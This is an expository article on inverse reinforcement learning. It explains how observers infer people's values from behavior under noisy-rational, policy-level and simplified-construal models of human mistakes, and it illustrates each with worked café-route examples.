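# Inferring values from people who plan on simplified models of the world

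## How an observer infers what a person wants from what they do

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer uses a person's behavior to estimate what that person wants. The person is called the demonstrator, and the observer may be another person or a machine. The problem comes up in economics, cognitive science and applied machine learning. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions social networking sites that choose stories and advertisements for users based on their past behavior. The problem is hard partly because people make mistakes, and an observer who treats those mistakes as what the person wanted will infer the wrong values.

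Take a walker who wants a coffee. Café X stands in a courtyard, and the only way in is an unmarked passage between two buildings. Café Y is on the street. The walker passes the mouth of the passage, carries on to Y and buys a coffee there. (The example adapts one from Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, where Alice settles for a fast-food place because she does not realize that an unlocked building leads to a bakery she would much prefer.)

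The walker may like café Y better. Or they may like café X better but have walked on by mistake while absorbed in a phone call. Or they may not have had the passage in mind at all, in which case going to Y was sensible. If so, the observer can't tell which café they prefer, because someone who never thinks of the passage will end up in Y either way.

People constantly infer what others want from what they do, mostly without effort. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically toward her goal, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand such as posting a letter. An observer needs a formal account of planning to compare such explanations precisely.

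### States, actions and value

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (here, the places the walker can be) and a set of actions (the steps the walker can take). A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. T describes the true dynamics, or how actions actually change the state of the world. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the walker got there.

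A reward function R gives each state or action a number for how much the demonstrator wants it, and it serves as the formal stand-in for values. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Finally, a policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state s under a policy is then

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

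The value of a state is the immediate reward from the next action plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to. V appears on both sides of the equation because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. An optimal policy maximizes the value of every state.

Suppose that entering X is worth 10 to the walker, entering Y is worth 6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The door of X is three steps away through the passage, and the door of Y is two steps away. Going to X has a value of 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, and going to Y has a value of 0.9² × 6, or about 4.9, so the best plan is to go to X.

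If the rewards stay the same but the walker believes the passage is a stretch of wall, no sequence of steps in the walker's picture of the street ends in X, and the best plan is to go to Y for 4.9. The walker's picture of how actions change the world is called the internal dynamics, and it can differ from T for many reasons, such as ignorance, inattention or a false belief. The walker wants the same things and plans flawlessly in both versions, but behaves differently.

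### Working backwards from behavior to reward

Planning runs from a reward function and dynamics to a policy. IRL runs the other way. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cast the task as an application of Bayes' rule, with the demonstrator's actions as evidence about the reward function:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) · P(R)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible each reward function was before the observer saw any behavior. In a navigation task, for example, an observer might expect most places to carry little reward and a few to carry a lot. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the observed behavior would be if the demonstrator had a given reward function. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate R and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

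An observer can't determine the likelihood of an action from a reward function alone. "The walker likes X" predicts what the walker will do only when combined with assumptions about what the walker knows about the street and how reliably the walker acts on that knowledge. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call these assumptions the model of behavior, and every IRL method has to assume one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, express the same dependence by writing the likelihood as a sum over planners, the possible ways of turning a reward into a policy. The sum has no definite value without prior probabilities for the planners.

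An example with two candidate rewards, "prefers X" and "prefers Y", shows how much the choice matters. Each has a prior probability of one half, and the figures are again only illustrative. Three observers see the same visits and apply Bayes' rule correctly, but they make different assumptions about what the walker knows. The first assumes that the walker knows the passage and picks the preferred café nine times in ten. One visit to Y raises this observer's probability for "prefers Y" to 0.9, and three independent visits raise it to 0.999. The second is certain that the walker has never thought of the passage and so would visit Y under either preference. This observer's probability stays at one half after one visit and after three. The third gives even odds to these two accounts of what the walker knows and arrives at about 0.63 after the first visit.

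An experiment by Baker and colleagues tested a case similar to the passage. Sixteen participants watched animated figures move through a simple maze toward one of three marked goals. At pauses in the animation, they rated how likely each goal was. In two of the conditions, the figure took the same path around a wall and then to goal B, but in one of them the wall had a gap. While the figure was still going around the wall, participants rated B significantly less likely if there was a gap. They seem to have reasoned that a figure heading for B would have gone through it.

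That is a good inference if the figure knows about the gap, but if the figure has overlooked it, the detour is no evidence against B. The formal model that Baker and colleagues fitted to these judgments rules out an overlooked gap, because it assumes that the agent perceives the whole maze and has accurate beliefs about it. They present this as a simplification of a more general scheme in which the agent's beliefs must be inferred too.

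### Why infer rewards instead of copying behavior

An observer could avoid the difficulty by learning the policy directly and doing in each state whatever the demonstrator did, which roboticists call behavior cloning. This gives poor guidance in states the demonstrator never visited. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) illustrates this with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's example routes. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection and may fail at an intersection the expert never visited. If the robot instead infers the expert's rewards, it can learn that the expert favors roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and plan a route through streets that appear in none of the examples.

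Inferring what people want has a further advantage over copying what they do, and it matters more when people make mistakes. A copy repeats the demonstrator's mistakes, but someone who knows what the demonstrator wants can do better than the demonstrator did. Armstrong and Mindermann list this among the reasons for preferring rewards to imitation. For example, a guide who knows about the passage and knows that the walker likes X can point out the passage.

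But mistakes about what a person wants also carry over to new situations. If the observer wrongly concludes that the walker prefers Y, that conclusion will affect what the observer recommends in another city, and the observer will still steer the walker away from X after somebody has put up a sign at the passage. If the observer had only copied the walker's habit, the error would have been confined to that street. Rane and colleagues give a higher-stakes example of people who do not apply for federal financial support because they do not know they are eligible. An observer who reads this as a lack of interest could withhold other offers that these people would welcome.

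Accurate predictions of a person's actions do not guarantee that an observer has inferred their values correctly. Evans and colleagues describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. An inferred reward is tested when circumstances change, or when someone uses it to help the person.

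### Several rewards fit the same behavior

Even when a demonstrator never makes a mistake, the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Ng and Russell, who described early algorithms for inferring rewards from behavior in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this degeneracy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for it. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. And the same behavior may be optimal for two quite different rewards in a particular environment. Ramachandran and Amir's small example of the third case amounts to a person who keeps going back to a bus station from which buses leave at random for two other places. The person may like the station,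 or either of the destinations.

Potential shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity. Suppose we add a bonus of 4.5 for stepping onto a street corner and a penalty of 5 for stepping off it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a penalty of 5 one step later counts as 4.5 now, so the two cancel for anyone who passes through, and no plan becomes better or worse relative to any other. The 5 is the corner's potential, and an observer can assign any potential to every state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for planners rewarded partly for keeping their choices random, any assignment of values to states is possible, because some reward function produces exactly those values and exactly the observed policy.

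Observing more of the same behavior does not resolve the ambiguity about what a person wants. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out precisely which rewards remain indistinguishable with unlimited observations, for perfect planners and for noisy ones. Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays fixed, because the remaining candidate rewards have the same optimal policies there. But if rewards may depend on the state an action leads to, and the dynamics of a new environment differ from the old ones in enough states, the old behavior puts essentially no constraint on the reward in the new environment. This is a problem because a main reason for inferring rewards was to use them in new environments.

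Part of that result is that behavior does not constrain the reward of a transition that cannot happen. In the café example, if builders had bricked up the passage, watching the street would never show how much the walker likes X. The same is true when the passage is open but the walker plans as if it were a wall, because the walker's choices then depend on the internal dynamics, not the true ones. The likelihood is flat with respect to X, which is why the second observer above stayed at one half.

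An observer can try to resolve the ambiguity by watching the demonstrator in other environments, such as a street where both cafés have their doors on the pavement. If the demonstrator plans optimally, enough variety in the environments removes all the ambiguity except differences of scale, which are harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that variety may not remove the ambiguity if the demonstrator plans badly in ways the observer does not know.

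### Three views of mistakes

An observer has to take a position on how people make mistakes, and three are in wide use. The oldest, the noisy-rational model, treats mistakes as random slips by someone who knows the true dynamics and takes better actions with higher probability, usually according to the softmax rule. The second treats many mistakes as good plans made on a simplified model of the world, and draws on value-guided construal, a psychological theory of which details people bother to represent. The third is skeptical of both. It holds that behavior alone cannot separate values from ignorance, because any reward function would produce the observed behavior under some way of planning.

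They disagree partly about whether what people leave out of their plans follows a pattern regular enough to model. They also disagree about what an observer can achieve. Showing that the slip model gets the walker wrong doesn't show how often or how badly it does so, or that an observer could recover the walker's picture of the street from a handful of walks. An observer who is ready to assume that the walker doesn't know about the passage can also make the opposite mistake, because the walker may know about it and just like the coffee at Y.

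## The view that mistakes are random noise around the best plan

The noisy-rational model assumes that the walker knows about the passage and usually, though not always, acts on that knowledge. Its central formula uses Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and planning well from then on. The probability of each action is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

where the sum covers every action b available in s. This is the softmax rule. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows, nearly all the probability moves to the best action.

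In the café example, going to X had a value of about 7.3 and going to Y about 4.9. If we treat this as a single choice between two routes, a walker who prefers X and has a β of 1 goes to Y about 8% of the time. With a β of 3, the walker goes to Y less than once in a thousand walks. Because β multiplies the values, doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a figure for β means little without the scale of the rewards.

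### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what other options are available, and the softmax rule has this property. In an essay for Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalls drawing on Luce and other psychologists to build discrete-choice models. In these models, an option's value has a part that the economist can predict, for example from its cost, and a random part that only the chooser knows. If the random parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, then the softmax rule gives the exact probability that an option has the highest value.

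Machine learning researchers derived the same rule from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most random distribution that fits the facts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the principle to model drivers' route choices from noisy and imperfect data. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) sets out the steps for a later version of the method. The observer describes each action by features, such as the type of road, and measures how much of each feature the demonstrator accumulates on average. The observer then looks for the most random policy with the same averages. The solution is a softmax policy, and the weights on the features serve as the reward function. One justification for choosing the most random policy is that it minimizes the expected prediction loss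 if an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data.

In this version the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomizing, which leads to a pair of "soft" value functions:

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σₐ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The first equation is a smoothed version of taking the maximum. With a β of 1, the soft value of the choice between the cafés is about 7.4, slightly above the 7.3 for X alone. The difference approaches zero as β grows. The second equation is the same as in ordinary planning. A computer can start from any guess and apply the two equations in turn until the values converge.

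Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a given reward function produces the same policy in the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model. The models differ in how they are interpreted: for the economist, a walker who goes to Y had a private reason that day and made no mistake, while in maximum-entropy IRL the walker was randomizing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule a third way, by assuming that a person settles for a result that is good enough on average. The lower that person's standards, the lower the β. An observer cannot determine from choices alone which of these explanations is true.

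The noisy-rational model's assumption about noise is separate from its assumption about what the walker knows. An observer could replace T in the second equation with the walker's internal dynamics without changing the softmax rule.

### Why it became the default

An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to permanently rule out the hypothesis that a person prefers X after seeing them absent-mindedly walk to Y once. The softmax rule gives every action a nonzero probability, so no single mistake can rule out the true reward. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modeling people, who often fall short of the best plan in complex tasks.

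Allowing for noise also does little harm when the person makes no mistakes. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that if a person always chooses the best option, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. A β that is too low only makes the observer less confident than the evidence allows.

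The model needs one number and no theory of psychology. The observer can treat a phone call, a miscounted street or a sudden craving for the pastries at Y as random, without having to identify which one it was. The model is also practical to compute. According to Gleave and Toyer, researchers have applied maximum entropy methods to images and to simulated robots with many joints, while full Bayesian IRL had worked only in small environments by 2022.

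The same rule is also attractive because it can interpret many kinds of behavior. Jeon and colleagues call this approach reward-rational choice. The observer specifies the options the person was choosing from and matches each one to a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) whose reward the observer can evaluate. The softmax rule then gives each option a probability that rises with the reward of its trajectory.

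| What the person does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every possible trajectory | That trajectory |
| Compares two trajectories | The two on show | That trajectory |
| Pushes a robot's arm to correct it | Every possible push | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches a robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Staying at the stopping point, or finishing the planned path |

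This lets a robot combine a demonstration on Monday with a correction on Tuesday in one calculation. But Jeon and colleagues point out that when nobody has listed the options a person is choosing from, the observer may be wrong about what they are. An observer of the walker would include the route through the passage, which the walker may never have considered.

The rule is still a standard working assumption. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the reward-rational format to six kinds of feedback, including ratings and descriptions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one softmax rule with one β for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative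 but calls the family of methods that includes maximum-entropy IRL "a dominant template for scalable IRL".

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) also treats mistakes as random noise, in a robot system that infers the purpose of a task from one to three demonstrations. A model trained on images and text proposes possible purposes, and a planner scores how sensible the demonstration would be under each. The scoring assumes softmax noise both in the person's choice of plan and in how they carried it out. The system's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of rival planning systems after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three. The rivals lacked the planner's scoring, so the comparison is better evidence for inferring purposes by inverting a planner than for this form of noise.

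### A mistake that happens once and a mistake that repeats

Suppose two options differ in value by 1 and a demonstrator has a β of 3. The softmax rule gives the worse option a probability of 1 / (1 + e³), or about 4.7%. An observer compares the hypothesis that the demonstrator has the true preference with the hypothesis that the two values are swapped. Each choice of the worse option multiplies the odds in favor of the swapped values by e³, or about 20, and each choice of the better option divides them by the same factor.

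The model handles scattered errors very well. If the demonstrator makes one wrong choice out of ten, the right choices outnumber the wrong ones by eight, and the data favor the true preference by a factor of more than ten billion.

Ten wrong choices in a row, however, have a probability of 0.047¹⁰, or about 6 in 10¹⁴, under the true preference and about 0.6 under the reversed preference. The reversed preference therefore makes these choices roughly ten trillion times as likely. An observer who began a million to one in favor of the true preference would end up about ten million to one against it.

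This conclusion is correct if slips are independent, because ten independent slips of this kind would almost never happen. But it is wrong if the walker has overlooked the passage. Whatever made the walker overlook it on the first day probably still does on the tenth, so the later visits add little information to the first. The observer treats one oversight as ten independent pieces of evidence and wrongly infers that the walker prefers Y.

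Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for groups. In their example, one demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions, and several others always take the worse one. The observer has set each person's β in advance, according to how reliable that person is. If the unreliable demonstrators have a β above zero, enough of them will make every best-fitting reward favor the worse action.

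### Fitting β to the person and the task

Researchers have proposed several repairs to the model, and the simplest is to measure β. Many papers leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead give a person a known reward function to pursue, fit β to how well the person does, and then use that β to infer unknown rewards. In simulated grid worlds with softmax demonstrators, the fitted value worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 when the demonstrator was very noisy.

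Ghosal and colleagues also fitted β separately for each type of feedback, since some types are harder to give than others. Seven people in one study answered comparisons and gave demonstrations with controls that slipped. Fitting β improved what the observer learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because an observer with too high a β treats mistakes as stronger evidence of a person's values than they are.

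In the ten-mistakes example, lowering β from 3 to 0.3 reduces the odds for the reversed preference from ten trillion to one to about 20 to one. That is an improvement, but the odds still favor the reversed preference, and after a hundred such choices they are back at ten trillion to one. Lowering β further can't fix this, because the two options are equally likely at β = 0 and the better option is more likely at any positive β. If somebody takes the worse option most of the time, the true preference cannot be the best explanation under this rule.

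Ghosal and colleagues simulated a case of this kind. Fitting β helped with simulated people who undervalued the future, but not with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Like the walker, these optimists planned using a model of the world's dynamics that differed from the true dynamics.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the state, so an observer can allow for more errors at a confusing junction than on a straight road. This helps if mistakes cluster in difficult places, but at each junction the better action still has to be at least as likely as the worse one.

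### Allowing for consistent mistakes

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) address the assumption of independence with the example of a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. B is best, but the commuter takes A four days in a row. If the observer knows the reward function and cannot revise it, the usual model still predicts B on the fifth day, because in that model past actions have no bearing on the next one once the state is known.

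Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the average total discounted reward from following the policy π. The model treats the demonstrator as drawing one policy and sticking to it. Better policies are more likely to be drawn, but a slightly inferior one still has a fair chance. Each action gives the observer more evidence about which policy the person drew, so after four days of A, the model predicts A again.

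The set of all policies is too large to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a short string of random numbers into a policy. They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The usual softmax model predicted the players' next moves no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained by behavior cloning on other people's games, although it learned about each player only from one episode of less than three minutes.

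This is strong evidence that people's deviations from the best plan are consistent, at least in that game. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that cannot explain behavior when the reward is known cannot recover the reward when it is unknown. They expect their own model to do better at recovering unknown rewards, but they left that task to future work, and the observer in their experiments already knew what the players wanted.

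The ten mistakes illustrate what it would do. Suppose the walker chooses once between two habits, always taking the better option or always taking the worse one, and their overall values differ by 1. With a β of 3, the worse habit has a probability of 4.7%, and so do ten wrong choices in a row. The odds for the reversed preference are therefore about 20 to one after the first wrong choice and stay there through the tenth. Repetition no longer creates false certainty, and an observer with good independent reasons to think that the walker likes X could keep that belief.

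The policy distribution still assumes that the walker plans with the true dynamics, and it doesn't explain why this walker has this habit. This can lead to wrong predictions when the street changes. If somebody puts up a sign at the passage, a walker who had overlooked the passage may switch to X the same day. An observer who explains the visits to Y as habit would expect them to continue, because that explanation assumes the walker already knew about the passage.

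## The view that mistakes are good plans made on a simplified model

Some researchers explain mistakes like the walker's by dropping the assumption that people plan with the true dynamics, while still assuming that they plan well.

This view could explain any walk if the observer were free to attribute any false picture of the street to the walker. It therefore needs an account of what people leave out and why. The main account is value-guided construal, where a construal is the simplified model a person plans on. According to this theory, people leave out a detail when keeping it in mind would take more effort than the resulting improvement in the plan is worth.

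### From bounded rationality to the cost of attention

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) set out to describe how organisms with limited computing ability could choose rationally. He came to argue that a good way of deciding has to suit the mind as well as the environment, so it can be rational to take the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this into a calculation. Among all the ways of thinking that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

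expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

People have reason to limit the effort they put into a decision, because whatever they use on one is unavailable for the next. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have mostly found good shortcuts in advance, and that people rely on those instead of weighing effort against benefit before every decision. They also think it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal, and they recommend resource rationality mainly as a way to turn assumptions about mental limits into testable models.

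Economists reached similar ideas by studying attention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modeled people as acting on observations that reach them through a channel that carries only so much information per second. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of consumers who keep spending as their bank balance falls, although they could check it for free.

Gabaix's *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014) comes closer to the walker's situation. In his model, a person first builds a simple picture of the world and then takes the best action given that picture. Every variable, such as the price of bread, gets an attention weight between 0 and 1. At 1 the person uses the true value, and at 0 the person uses a default, typically the average. The weight is higher for variables that vary a lot and that ought to change the person's action, and it falls as attention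 takes more effort. If attending to a variable takes a fixed amount of effort, the person gives it either full attention or none, and ignores every variable whose importance falls below a threshold. Gabaix prefers to assume that effort grows in proportion to the weight, partly because fixed effort makes the calculations intractable.

Gabaix also points out that when shoppers barely react to a price, an economist who assumes they notice everything will conclude that they don't much mind paying it, when they may not have looked. An observer makes the same error by inferring from the walker's visits to Y that the walker doesn't care for X.

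### How value-guided construal works

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, applied this kind of reasoning to plans with many steps. They describe somebody moving a coffee table in a living room who has thought about how the table will move but not about the couch. The plan looks fine until the person backs into the couch.

The theory divides the true dynamics of a task into primitive cause-effect relationships, such as what happens when you walk into the couch. Each relationship φ gives a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of a state s, an action a and a next state s′. A construal c is a subset of these relationships. To get the dynamics that the person plans with, we multiply the numbers for the relationships in the subset, and rescale the results so that the probabilities sum to one:

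P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ ∏_{φ∈c} φ(s′ | s, a)

In the mazes that Ho and colleagues used, pressing an arrow key moves a dot one square with probability 0.99999 and leaves it in place with probability 0.00001. Suppose an obstacle in the next square gives 0 to entering that square and 1 to staying put. Multiplying the two pairs gives 0 for entering and 0.00001 for staying, so after rescaling, the dot is certain to stay. If the person leaves the obstacle out of the construal, only the first pair remains, and the plan runs through the obstacle.

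A passage through a wall is slightly harder to represent, because if one relationship gives an outcome zero probability, no other relationship can make it possible. The wall therefore has to leave a tiny probability of getting through, and the passage has to make staying put unlikely enough to outweigh the wall's effect.

The construal has the same rewards, states and actions as the real task, so someone who forgets the couch still wants the table in the same corner.

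Given a construal, the person finds the best policy π_c for its dynamics, a step Ho and colleagues call the inner loop. The person then carries out that policy in the real task, under the true dynamics. The construal's behavioral utility, U(π_c), is the policy's expected reward in the real task. A construal that leaves out the couch therefore has low utility, even though the plan made on it looked perfect.

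Each construal also has a cognitive cost, which Ho and colleagues set equal to the number of relationships in it, |c|. The value of representation is the difference:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

In the outer loop, the person chooses a construal by the same softmax rule that the noisy-rational model uses for actions:

P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

The temperature α has the opposite effect to β. A low α means that the person nearly always picks the construal with the highest value. Ho and colleagues used an α of 0.1, which corresponds to a β of 10.

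Most of the simplification the theory predicts is harmless. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) describe a driver who wants to overtake a car on a highway. A second car is in the passing lane, and a third is parked at the side of the road. Forgetting the car in the passing lane could cause a crash, while forgetting the parked car changes nothing, so the best construal leaves out only the parked car. A driver who plans with this construal drives exactly like someone who attends to everything, and an observer would see no mistake.

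### A wall and a passage

Simplification leads to mistakes when including a detail would improve the plan, but by too little to justify the effort of representing it. Suppose that each step lowers a person's utility by 1 and each detail they represent lowers it by 1.5. Wall A blocks the direct route, and the way around it takes 12 steps. Passage B shortens the trip to 11 steps. The person can represent both details, one of them or neither.

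| What the person represents | What the person does | Behavioral utility | Value at 1.5 per detail | Value at 0.5 per detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Walks into the wall and gets stuck | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Passage B only | Walks into the wall and gets stuck | −100 | −101.5 | −100.5 |
| Wall A only | Walks the 12-step detour | −12 | −13.5 | −12.5 |
| Wall A and passage B | Walks the 11-step route | −11 | −14 | −12 |

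The figure of −100 comes from the discount factor of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues used to keep values finite. With that discount, a reward of −1 per step forever adds up to −100. The table's values for the two routes that reach the goal are undiscounted.

When the penalty for keeping a detail in mind is 1.5, the best construal includes the wall and leaves out passage B, because the passage would save one step, worth 1. The person therefore takes the longer way and will do so again tomorrow. When the penalty is 0.5, the best construal includes the passage, and the person uses it. The two construals tie when the penalty equals the value of the step saved.

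With an α of 0.1, a difference of 0.5 in value makes one construal about 148 times as likely as the other. The person for whom each detail lowers a construal's value by 1.5 therefore leaves out the passage 99.3% of the time. The probability that the person has a given detail in mind is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it. Here it is nearly 100% for the wall and 0.7% for the passage. Ho and colleagues calculated this probability for every obstacle in their mazes, and people tended to remember the high-probability obstacles better.

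To find out that B isn't worth representing, the person would have to compare plans with and without B, which requires already having B in mind. Ho and colleagues made the comparison by computer. For a maze with seven obstacles, this means planning on all 128 subsets. They warn that their procedure does not describe how people think, and they leave open how people find good construals. A later proposal, the just-in-time model, is that people add details while they plan. Lieder and Griffiths would explain people's ability to find good construals partly by past experience. A person who has learned that side passages in this town rarely save much time can ignore them all without examining each one.

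Ho and colleagues also worked out a version in which a person can revise the construal at every step, and only the details they add take mental effort. A walker could then set out with the first few corners in mind and think about later ones on the way. Because each addition takes effort, the person has a reason to keep the same construal from one step to the next.

### Inferring the reward and the simplified model together

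An observer who accepts this account has to infer both what a person wants and how that person construes the world, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. Rane and colleagues mention someone who stands in a bike lane without being aware of it. An observer who assumes that this person is planning with an accurate model of the world may conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

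Rane and colleagues write T̃ for the dynamics that the demonstrator plans with and apply Bayes' rule to the pair:

P(R, T̃ | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

P(behavior | R, T̃) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; R, T̃)

The second line multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions under a softmax policy for reward R and dynamics T̃. The observer can therefore allow for slips as well as simplification. To learn about the reward alone, the observer sums the joint probabilities over all candidates for T̃. If the observer puts all prior probability on the true dynamics, the calculation reduces to the noisy-rational model.

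This is called joint inference, and its results depend heavily on the prior P(R, T̃). The equation allows any prior. The simplest choice is a free prior, in which what the demonstrator wants has no bearing on what they overlook:

P(R, T̃) = P(R) · P(T̃)

But if value-guided construal is right, the two are connected. People decide what to keep in mind according to what it is worth to them, and that depends on the reward. The prior is then

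P(R, c) = P(R) · P(c | R), with P(c | R) ∝ exp(VOR(c; R) / α)

where VOR(c; R) is the value of representation for somebody with reward R.

The café example shows the difference. Y is worth 6, and the distances and discount factor are the same as before. Suppose keeping the passage in mind carries a penalty of 1, α is 1, and the walker makes no slips. The observer considers three possible values for X, each high enough to make X the better destination.

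| Worth of X | Gain from using the passage, before effort | Chance that the walker leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2 | 68% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 19% |
| 20 | 9.7 | 0.02% |

The observer now sees the walker go to Y and compares each of these possibilities with the hypothesis that the walker prefers Y. A walker who prefers Y would certainly go there, so the visit favors that hypothesis by about 1.5 to 1 over a slight preference for X, about 5 to 1 over the moderate preference, and thousands to 1 over the strong one. Under a free prior that gives even odds on whether the walker has the passage in mind, the visit favors a preference for Y by 2 to 1 in all three cases.

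So an observer who uses the reward to predict what people overlook can learn something even from a person who may have overlooked the passage. The walker might like X a little better than Y, but probably doesn't adore X, because somebody who did would probably have kept the way there in mind. An observer with a free prior can't draw this conclusion.

But the conclusion holds only if the walker could have considered the passage. Participants in the maze experiments could see every obstacle before they planned. A newcomer who has never heard of the passage hasn't considered it and left it out, and may love X or any other café hidden behind it. Lieder and Griffiths allow for such cases with a version of their formula that uses the information a person has so far, instead of the true environment, to evaluate a way of thinking. For a newcomer, a free prior may be the better assumption, because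 an observer who applies the reward-guided prior will mistake ignorance of the passage for lack of interest in the cafés behind it.

### Habits of attention

Banerjee and colleagues occupy a middle position between the two priors. They add a bias term H to the value of representation, so that

P(C | s) ∝ exp(VOR(s, C) + H(s, C))

where C is the set of objects that the person attends to in state s. The bias covers habits that have little to do with the task at hand. For example, somebody who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice on every road, and somebody from southern California may ignore it.

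One of Banerjee and colleagues' simulated streets has two ice patches, each of which makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. Hitting a parked car gives a reward of -100, and reaching the goal gives 100. A driver who attends to everything avoids both patches. Banerjee and colleagues gave another driver a moderate bias against noticing ice, which took 10 off the score of a construal for each ice patch in it. This driver went over one patch but still avoided the other. With a bias of 100 per patch, the driver went over both and risked hitting the parked cars. When the bias is weak, the rewards largely determine what the driver notices. When it is very strong, we can infer little about what the driver wants from what the driver overlooks, as under a free prior.

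Banerjee and colleagues also depart from the original theory by removing whole objects from the person's model, along with any reward or penalty attached to them. A driver who overlooks a traffic cone therefore plans as if hitting it had no penalty. The observer must be careful not to infer from this that the driver doesn't mind hitting cones.

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the reward and only needs to estimate the bias, and they leave joint inference to future work. With λ for the strength of the biases, an observer who knew neither would use

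P(R, λ | behavior) ∝ P(R) · P(λ) · Σ_C P(C | R, λ) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; R, C)

The observer multiplies the probabilities of all the actions under each construal, then adds up the results across construals. This order assumes that a person keeps one construal for the whole trip, so a single oversight can account for a long series of wrong turns. If the observer instead summed over construals separately at each step, every wrong turn would count as a new oversight.

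### How these mistakes differ from random slips

A noisy-rational person with a β of 3 takes the 12-step route instead of the 11-step one 4.7% of the time, and that rate can't exceed half at any β. A person whose model leaves out passage B takes the longer route 99.3% of the time. So if someone makes the same mistake most of the time, that is evidence that they are planning on a simplified model rather than slipping, provided the observer knows the reward.

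Mistakes from simplification need not repeat, though. If two construals have nearly the same value and the person chooses between them again each day, the person will use the passage on some days and not on others. Someone watching only the route could easily mistake this for noise.

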